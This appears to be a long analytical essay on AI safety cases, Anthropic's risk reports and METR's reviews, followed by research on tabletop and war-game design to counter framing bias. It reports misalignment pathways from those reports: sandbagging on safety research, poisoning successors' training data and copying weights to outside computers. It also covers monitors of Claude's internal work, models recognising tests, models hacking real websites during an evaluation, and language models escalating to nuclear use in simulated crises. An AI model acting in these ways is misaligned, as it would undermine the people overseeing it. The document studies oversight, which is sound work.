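Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen (2024) sorted the possible arguments in an AI safety case into four types. An inability argument is that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. A control argument is that outside measures would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that it would behave well even though it could do great harm. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned people's trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability at first and on the other arguments as AI became more capable.

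An inability argument is attractive because the developer doesn't have to know the model's goals or who will use it. But the evidence consists of the model's failures, which are hard to interpret. Solving an attack task would show that the grid agent has the ability, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or bad instructions.

A fixed set of tasks becomes less informative as the agent improves. Suppose the company has 50 attack tasks and the agent solves 10 of them. When the next version solves 20, the company can see that it is more capable. Once a version solves 49, its successor can solve only one more, whether it is slightly or vastly more capable. The company then needs harder tasks, and people who can write and grade them, at the time when knowing the agent's capability matters most.

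Anthropic has already run into this problem. In its August risk report on an unreleased internal model, the company was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

One newer test shows how hard it is to state a margin of safety. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's long commentary on the August report, describes a benchmark of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 found the root cause of 62.8 per cent of them. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent, so the inability claim still has some margin.

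However, Anthropic had removed the problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could already solve reliably. If those made up half of the original collection, and Model 2 could solve them too, it would solve

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.628 = 81 per cent

of the original collection. The half is an invented figure, and the 85 per cent line presumably refers to the harder problems. But a reader who sees only "62.8 per cent" may underestimate how much of the researchers' past work the model can do.

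### What Anthropic's reports include

Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed public arguments of this kind, and the threats they cover have changed over time. In the pilot report, published in October, Anthropic (2025) considered whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions of their own accord, such as sabotaging the company's work. It concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

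The pilot did not cover deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic explained that its safety policy had so far dealt mainly with misuse, and that the report was practice for future obligations concerning a model's own behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made the same separation. This division is reasonable, but some threats involve both misuse and the model's own behaviour. For example, an employee could secretly train a model to sabotage the company.

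The company published broader reports that year. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. A separate claim, that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, covers the disloyal employee. The section on research discusses rivalry between states, including the worry that an authoritarian government could turn a lead in AI into military power.

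For misalignment, the report makes eight main claims and describes eight pathways to catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, poison the training data of its successors, copy itself to outside computers or undermine decisions in a major government. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

The report's misalignment section covers only existing models and excludes honest mistakes and careless programming. The report focuses on catastrophes, so its main argument leaves out job losses. It also does not count cyberattacks among its core threats, apparently because Anthropic does not consider them catastrophic enough on their own. Mowshowitz understands that reasoning but thinks the report should have included them anyway.

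If the agent in the invented blackout misread a frozen sensor, its behaviour would be an honest mistake and would not count as misalignment, however many people lost power.

The whole misalignment argument depends on the seventh claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the eight pathways cover the danger well enough. Mowshowitz disputes this, arguing that Anthropic had thought carefully about those eight threats and prepared for them, so its success against them is a poor guide to how it would handle a threat it had not thought of.

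The list of pathways also influences which evidence Anthropic collects. According to Mowshowitz, automated monitors read the records of Claude's work inside the company and look for five kinds of behaviour, one of which is anything that contributes to the eight pathways. Most of the others are broader, such as deceiving users or weakening security. Mowshowitz would add a category for anything the monitors can't explain.

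A recent evaluation gave reason for such caution. Models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records.

### What the reviewers could see

The evaluation group METR has reviewed these reports since the pilot. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence behind it, as did Anthropic's internal reviewers.

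METR (2026) went further in reviewing the automated research section of the February report. Anthropic argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

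METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, long before it could do all of the research itself. This omission follows from the claim. Someone trying to show that a model can't replace researchers will ask the staff whether it can, and a "no" reassures them. If the claim had been that the model was not dangerously accelerating research, the same staff would have had to say how much faster they were working.

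METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A safety case can therefore be weak even when its conclusion is correct, and waiting to see whether a catastrophe happened would not reveal the weakness.

A reviewer who receives only the finished report is much less likely to notice what it leaves out. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

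### Not yet by a factor of two

By August, Anthropic was addressing acceleration directly. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in the company's safety policy. A model meets it when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI could plausibly be the cause.

Anthropic's public report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account of METR's findings, describes how the two versions differed. The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration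 of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The August report had therefore understated the acceleration, though it was not necessarily wrong about the immediate danger.

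The threshold helps explain how this could happen. Estimates of 1.2 and 1.97 support the claim "not yet by a factor of 2" equally well, because both are below 2, but they are very different for somebody deciding how soon to prepare. If the estimate is 1.97 and errors are equally likely in either direction, the chance that the true value is 2 or more is almost 50 per cent. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but hardly enough to justify an unqualified "not yet".

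METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

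Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, and publishing the evidence could even make the risk worse. But the redactions prevent most readers from looking for defeaters in that evidence.

### Asking authors to attack their own case

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University, developed eliminative argumentation, one of two methods meant to build the search for defeaters into the writing of a safety case. Its principle is that confidence should come from removing reasons for doubt rather than from adding supporting evidence.

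Authors look for three kinds of defeater. Suppose the claim is that the grid agent asks for approval before a large disconnection. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recorded case in which the agent did not ask. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as incomplete test logs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the tests may never have included a storm. The authors then have to eliminate each defeater with evidence or reasoning, which may have defeaters of its own.

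They record the result as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. A case with twelve defeaters, all eliminated, scores 12|12. If an outsider adds four that nobody has answered, the score becomes 12|16, although the agent's safety hasn't changed. A perfect score can therefore reflect either hard work or a short list of defeaters.

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020, has stricter rules for the argument itself. Authors should justify each step from sub-claims to claim. They should also search actively for defeaters, which are doubts about the argument, and keep them in the finished case with the answers so that reviewers can see them. The aim is a case so thorough that no credible new information would overturn it.

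Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend measuring how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One such measure is based on the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

Doing this for the Nimrod would have made it harder to regard the aircraft as safe anyway. Suppose, with an invented figure, that an unsafe fleet would have a fatal fire once in 25 years on average, and that a safe one would never have any. The chance that the unsafe fleet goes 30 years without such a fire is exp(−30/25), or 30 per cent, so a clean record of that length favours safety by about 3.3 to 1. For the twelve years after the last design flaw, the chance is exp(−12/25), or 62 per cent, and the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1.

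Both methods should help with the kind of bias Leveson describes, because authors have to argue against themselves. They are less helpful against a frame that the authors do not notice. A defeater is a reason to doubt a particular claim, so a list of defeaters for "the agent asks for approval" will contain reasons why it might not ask, but is unlikely to include the neighbouring state. The Nimrod case could also have listed a fuel leak as a defeater and then dismissed it by citing the thirty-year record.

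The misalignment section of the August risk report, for example, has four headings under "Limitations": models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, they may recognise tests more often, and some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. All four are serious doubts about the models, and the first would undermine much of the argument. The limits of the company's monitoring are in an appendix, and the separate section on considerations outside the scope does not count against the rating.

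The report also contains a review by Claude, which asked whether Anthropic's training might have taught models to do well on its alignment tests. An AI reviewer brings different habits to the search for defeaters than a human does, but Claude belongs to the family of models under assessment.

A better check is to compare lists from people who worked separately. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the authors find *a* defeaters, outsiders find *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

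*ab*/*m*.

Suppose the authors list ten defeaters and the outsiders eight, with two in common. The estimated total is 40. The two groups have found 16 between them, so about 24 are still missing. Now suppose the outsiders read the authors' case first and, as a result, six of their eight defeaters match the authors'. The estimate drops to about 13, of which the groups have found 12, and the case looks almost complete. Even the estimate of 40 is probably too low, because some defeaters are easier to find than others.

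The order in which outsiders work can therefore matter. A small overlap between their own list and the case is a warning if they wrote the list before reading the case. If they read the case first, a large overlap may only show that they have adopted its frame.

A METR staff member ran a small trial of this kind on Anthropic's internal monitoring. Mowshowitz reports that the tester found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This suggests that Anthropic had found the worst ones, but since one outsider found several it had missed, there are probably more.

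## Design practices that counter the starting frame, and how well they work

Outsiders who list their doubts before reading a safety case have not yet adopted its frame. Organisers of a risk exercise can similarly collect participants' own ideas before showing them the official account. They can also interrupt a discussion that has settled on one account, or compare groups that started with different ones. Psychologists have tested several of these practices, though mostly on students and on problems unrelated to AI.

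### Before anyone speaks

The simplest practice is to have each participant write a private list of risks before the discussion. An experiment about a student election shows that the list is not enough by itself.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight qualities that students valued, and the other two had four each. In 18 groups, every member read the full descriptions, and 83 per cent of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member read about only two of A's eight strengths but all four of A's weaknesses. Each of these groups still had every fact among its members, but only 18 per cent chose A.

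The experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information. Before meeting, members had also recorded their preferences and written down everything they remembered. But the procedure did not include reading those lists aloud, and the discussions mostly went over what everybody already knew. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found the same pattern. Groups talk much more about common than unique information, and they are less likely to find the right answer when each member has only part of the facts. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three choose between two professors, and found that the quality of the decision depended only on how much of the unique information came up.

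A chair should therefore go round the table, taking one item from each list at a time until every item has been raised. In the blackout exercise, a player who had written down the neighbour's threat would have to mention it, even if everybody else wanted to talk about sensors.

People can still list only what they know and consider relevant. For its report on *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or threats to humanity, and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Compared with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, these questions were more often about harm from AI (20 against 7 per cent) and alignment (20 against 12 per cent). They were less often about social, political or economic matters (24 against 33 per cent), so the interviews did not broaden coverage of every topic. The interviews also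 began by asking for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which is not a neutral opening.

Guide words are meant to help people think of possibilities they would otherwise miss. In a hazard and operability study, a method from the chemical industry, engineers combine each function of a plant with words such as "no", "more", "late", "reverse" and "other than". For the grid agent's job of opening circuit breakers, "more" means opening forty breakers instead of two, and "other than" might mean that somebody else is giving the instructions. This is like adding branches to a fault tree, except that the team has to work out what belongs on each branch.

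However, guide words describe departures from what a system is supposed to do, so the team would consider a neighbouring government's misreading of the blackout only if it counted how the network looks from abroad as one of the network's functions. Organisers could add prompts such as "because of a competitor" or "as seen by a rival", but they would then be choosing the frames again.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

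A premortem is a review held before a plan goes ahead. In the psychologist Gary Klein's version, which Collins describes in *The premortem*, the leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. Members write down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention, then take turns reading them out.

Supporters often cite an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) in which people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened. Collins points out that the experimenters did not assess the quality of the reasons, although Klein later described the result as a 30 per cent improvement in identifying reasons correctly.

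Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 flu under five conditions. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. This is useful against overconfidence, but a group can lose confidence in a plan without identifying any new risks.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes, is a better test of this question. They randomly divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Judges who didn't know which method each team had used found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible on the premortem teams' lists. Those teams were also better at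 spotting the hard-to-predict problems that had occurred in the real project that the scenario was based on. With about 20 teams, this is decent evidence that premortems help teams find a wider range of risks. But all the teams read the same briefing, so the experiment can't show whether a premortem would help a team overcome a misleading briefing.

Imagining failure seems to matter more than imagining the future in general. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students to evaluate a university's response to a security breach. Students who imagined that the response had failed lost significantly more confidence than a control group, but those who imagined that it had succeeded did not. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group. The sample was too small to rule out a difference, but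 the result gives some support to doing premortems privately before a meeting, when the group has not yet agreed on anything.

Premortems can also introduce a frame of their own. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi and two co-authors, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Doing a premortem made participants less confident, but also more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. It did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results.

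If managers at the network company behaved the same way, a premortem would lead them to mention hackers and hostile neighbours more often and the early launch less often. That might balance an exercise that opened with a technical failure, but it would make one that opened with misuse more one-sided. A facilitator could ask for two lists, one of causes within the company's control and one of causes outside it.

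In government, premortems also carry political risks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that news of a premortem may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy, and that some participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay the plan. They have therefore held premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This probably makes people more candid, but it also means no one can compare the group's conclusions with the next group's.

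### Considering the opposite

A facilitator can also stop a discussion and ask why its current conclusion might be wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this approach in two experiments, on how people judge new evidence about social issues and how they check their impressions of someone's personality. Getting participants to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair as possible. This suggests that a facilitator should give people a specific task instead of reminding them to keep an open mind.

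The technique also reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that a suggested value had less influence on experts who had listed arguments against it. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, reports a large effect of anchoring overall, but a smaller one or none when experimenters tried to counteract it or when the anchor was a random number. A briefing's contents are chosen deliberately, so organisers can't count on players to disregard them as they might a random number. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, found that mental load strengthens anchoring. Crisis exercises often create such a load on purpose by adding bad news while players are still dealing with earlier problems.

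Considering the opposite is easier with a number than with a frame. The opposite of "the estimate is too high" is that it is too low, but the opposite of "the agent malfunctioned" could be that somebody misused it, a rival state provoked the incident, or the agent did what it was supposed to do. A group that thinks of misuse may feel that it has considered the alternative and never discuss political causes.

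### A careful method that did not help

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which intelligence agencies teach, avoids this problem by having analysts consider every explanation at once. They make a table of hypotheses and evidence, mark where the evidence conflicts with each hypothesis, and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. American and British government handbooks include the method.

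*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom were randomly chosen for a half-day course in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). All 50 then had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH picked the likeliest tribe, as did 8 of 24 who did not. Only 3 of the ACH group took population shares into account, compared with 13 of the other 25.

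The numbers in the task show why this matters. The Acanda make up 5 per cent of the population and the Conda 30 per cent. Once an analyst has combined all the information correctly, the probability is 8 per cent for the Acanda and 46 per cent for the Conda. Dividing each probability by the tribe's share of the population shows how strongly the evidence alone supports it:

8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 for the Acanda, and 46 ÷ 30 = 1.5 for the Conda.

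An analyst who looked only at the evidence would therefore judge the two about equally likely, even though there are six times as many Conda. Similarly, a group that compared explanations of the blackout without asking how often sensors fail and how often states sabotage power networks could give far too much weight to sabotage.

Only 5 of the 25 people using ACH followed its rule of relying solely on evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment was partly a test of how well people apply the method after half a day. ACH did help them notice evidence, as 23 identified all 12 relevant items, compared with 17 in the other group. The experiment couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation that the briefing omits, because the task named all four tribes.

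### Sincere and assigned disagreement

A chair who wants the group to consider a different explanation can appoint a devil's advocate to argue for it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared this with sincere dissent and found that people came up with more and better solutions when the dissenter really disagreed. Listeners may dismiss an argument more easily if they know the speaker was assigned to make it.

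The student election also suggests that groups need somebody who believes in the missing option. Seven groups chose Candidate A although their members had only fragments of the case for A, and all seven happened to include at least two people who already preferred A. Disagreement alone did not help. Stasser and Titus gave some groups information that split their members between B and C, expecting the conflict to bring out more facts, but only 12 per cent of those groups chose A. In the blackout exercise, engineers and police officers could likewise argue fiercely without anybody mentioning the neighbouring state.

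Assigned roles still have some value. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups using a formal advocacy procedure discussed more information than groups that talked freely, including more information that only one member had. An organiser who can't find a sincere advocate for each frame could assign the roles and give each advocate facts the others don't have. A sincere advocate would be better, such as someone who already worries about rivalry between states.

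### Different openings for different groups

All of these practices are used within a single group, where people hear one another and may develop the same blind spot. Organisers can also run parallel groups with different openings and combine their findings. Someone should then compare the groups' complete lists before the groups meet, because a joint discussion could again concentrate on what the groups have in common.

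In a 2020 dissertation on national security games, Elizabeth Bartels used the term "alternative conditions" for games that compare decisions under different circumstances. Designers run the game several times, changing a chosen feature and keeping the rest as similar as they can.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) shows how a war game can test the effects of its own scenario. The designers divided 107 national security experts into 21 teams, each advising the American president during a crisis near Taiwan. They randomly varied the accuracy of an AI weapon, the crew's training and, later in the game, whether China wanted to escalate. China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the crew's training did not. The weapon's accuracy seemed to have an effect, but there were too few teams to be sure. Each of the three features had two versions, which made eight combinations,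 with fewer than three teams for each on average.

### A crossover design for the blackout

An organiser could test the effect of order in an ordinary tabletop exercise. For the blackout, the material would go into three folders: the agent's logs and test results, the contractor's account, and the trade dispute together with the company's rush to match its competitor. Half of the groups would receive the folders in that order and the other half in reverse. The procedure has seven steps:

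1. The designers check that no folder settles the cause, since the order would then hardly matter.
2. They draw lots to assign people to groups and groups to orders. Each facilitator runs both orders equally often.
3. Participants learn only that the power failed while an AI agent was running the network. They privately write down what they would investigate and do. The question is open, because a list of causes would introduce the frames too early.
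4. Each group opens one folder at a time, discusses it and records a provisional decision.
5. After the third folder, all members receive a sheet with every fact, each in a different random order. The group agrees on the main cause and five recommendations.
6. Members privately write down the main cause and their own recommendations again.
7. An assistant removes any clue to the order and shuffles the answers. Two coders who do not know the order classify each recommendation as technical, misuse, political or useful whatever the cause.

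The organisers should choose the main measure in advance, for example whether a group names technical failure as the main cause. Otherwise they could look through dozens of comparisons and report the one that happened to differ.

Path dependence would appear as differences between groups that remain after all of them have read every folder. Differences after the first folder mean little, because the groups have seen different facts by then. If groups that started with the technical folder still favour technical failure at the end, the first folder has had a lasting influence. If they favour political conflict, the last folder has had more influence than the first.

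The private answers help show where the effect occurs. If the groups' recommendations differed by order but their members' private ones did not, the opening would have influenced how the groups reached agreement, perhaps through the headings on the whiteboard, without changing what people believed.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a study of how people handle complicated evidence, gives some reason to expect an effect. It found that participants' assessment of each new item depended significantly on what they believed at the time. But the study had only 24 participants, according to Dhami and colleagues, and the participants were not making decisions as a committee.

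### Why a few runs prove little

The sample size is again the number of groups, not the number of participants. Suppose the organisers run two groups in each order, and both groups that opened with the technical folder score higher on technical failure than the other two. There are six ways to pick two groups out of four, so if order made no difference, these two would still come out on top one time in six. This is the strongest possible result in the predicted direction, so the smallest possible one-sided *p*-value is 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

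With *n* groups in each order, the smallest possible value is

1 / C(2*n*, *n*),

where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* groups from 2*n*. For four groups in each order, this is 1/70, or about 1.4 per cent. If the organisers did not predict which folder would have more influence, they should double these values, because they would have been equally impressed by the opposite result.

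A low *p*-value may be unlikely even when it is possible. Suppose the order has a very large effect, so that 75 per cent of groups that open with the technical folder blame technical failure, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

| Groups in each order | Smallest one-sided *p*-value | Chance of a result below 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/20 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/70 | 10% |
| 10 | 1/184,756 | 62% |

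With four groups in each order, only a perfect split would be enough, and the chance of that is 0.75⁸, or 10 per cent. An organiser who found no effect after eight sessions would therefore have learned very little. A more detailed measure, such as the share of recommendations that are technical, could raise that chance somewhat.

Counting participants instead of groups makes weak evidence look strong. Eight groups of 12 contain 96 people, but if the correlation between answers within a group is 0.3, the answers carry only as much information as

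96 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) = 22

independent ones.

Twenty sessions are too many for most organisers. But RAND has already run hundreds in its series on AI, so it could randomise the order of the evidence in sessions it would hold anyway. Smaller organisations could use the same set of folders and pool their results, provided each ran both orders.

### What one official guide asks facilitators to do

*Test your scenario* (2026), from Australia's National AI Centre, offers businesses three ready-made tabletop exercises: a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate and a grant application with inaccurate citations. A session takes 60 minutes and has three to five participants, including the facilitator. Participants first see the scenario on the day, and the facilitator may adapt the discussion but not the core scenario.

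The National AI Centre gives facilitators plenty of advice on steering the discussion, nearly all of it towards governance. It says they should redirect discussion of how the AI works towards accountability and decision-making. If participants focus on fixing the chatbot or blaming its supplier, the facilitator should encourage them to "step back" and consider oversight and harm to customers. The session ends with up to three priority governance issues and one to three actions.

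This is a legitimate scope for an exercise whose stated purpose is to improve governance, and it stops technical staff from taking over the meeting. But the guide has no step for questioning the opening account, so a participant who thinks the chatbot has a dangerous technical fault may be unable to discuss it. The resulting list of governance problems is therefore not evidence that governance was the company's main weakness.

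Advice for people who commission war games starts with the question they want answered. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* explains that broad questions tend to produce topics for further study, while focused ones tend to produce specific hypotheses. A sponsor who asks "How should we govern our chatbot?" has chosen much of the frame before the designer starts work.

The Australian format can be improved because the facilitator is free to adapt the discussion. Participants could spend five minutes writing down their worries about the company's AI before they see the scenario, and ten minutes on a premortem later. These additions would leave 25 of the 40 minutes scheduled for discussion, or about eight minutes each for technical failure, misuse and political conflict. Three short conversations may produce a longer list of risks than one long conversation, but no workable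 plan for dealing with any of them.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the purpose of the exercise. A hospital that wants its staff to practise switching off a faulty system should probably spend the whole hour on that. A ministry deciding which dangers to spend money on has more reason to cover each one in less depth.

### Language models as designers and players

Language models could make some of these practices much faster, because they can draft ten openings in the time a person needs for one. The National AI Centre used AI to help generate the concepts for its three scenarios, but all three are about an ordinary organisation that uses AI carelessly. That similarity may reflect what the Centre asked for.

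In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) think models are most useful for writing war games, helping to run them and analysing the notes afterwards. They suggest having a model check a scenario for implausible details that might make players argue with it. This should make sessions smoother, but arguing with the briefing is also one way players resist a misleading frame. Organisers could use the same check to look for other explanations that fit the facts.

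There is a little evidence that AI assistants widen people's options. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel ran with six human players. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey had received a suggestion they had not considered. With only six players, that was probably three people out of four.

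The same project shows how a model can narrow the choices. Players picked assistants with personalities such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Tactician. When one player asked the Tactician about Ukraine, its answer focused on the country's immediate role, although the player had not asked for a short-term view. In earlier tests, a small model often favoured diplomatic negotiation even when that did not suit its assigned personality. If every player had used that model, most of the advice might have favoured negotiation despite the apparent variety of personalities.

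Other models tend to escalate. Panda and Reddie discuss an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three advanced models played against one another in nuclear crises and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. Panda and Reddie suspect that the models learned from writings on strategy that cover threats much more than backing down. In their view, such games are evidence about language models, not about how people would behave.

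Replacing people with models does not remove the problem of facts being scattered across a group. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 tasks similar to the student election. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people, and each has a private fact that helps rule out a bridge or a tunnel. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 per cent of the time, while groups with the facts split among their members were right 30.1 per cent of the time. On the three tasks that people also tried, human groups were right 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts from the start.

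The models tended to agree early, based on information they all had, and larger groups did worse. Much stronger models have appeared since, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group. Simple rules for sharing information improved the results substantially, just as a chair can improve a human meeting by asking each participant for every item on their list.

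Simulated players may also bring less variety than their descriptions suggest. Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the Taiwan game as teams of experts, and the simulated players rarely disagreed. Describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions. Those models are long obsolete, and newer ones may play their roles better, but an organiser should test whether they do before relying on a simulated panel for a range of opinions.

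None of these studies measured whether scenarios written by models contain more or fewer frames than scenarios written by people. An easy test would be to have several models and several human designers each write an opening for the same blackout, then have coders count the causes, actors and responses in each without knowing who wrote it.
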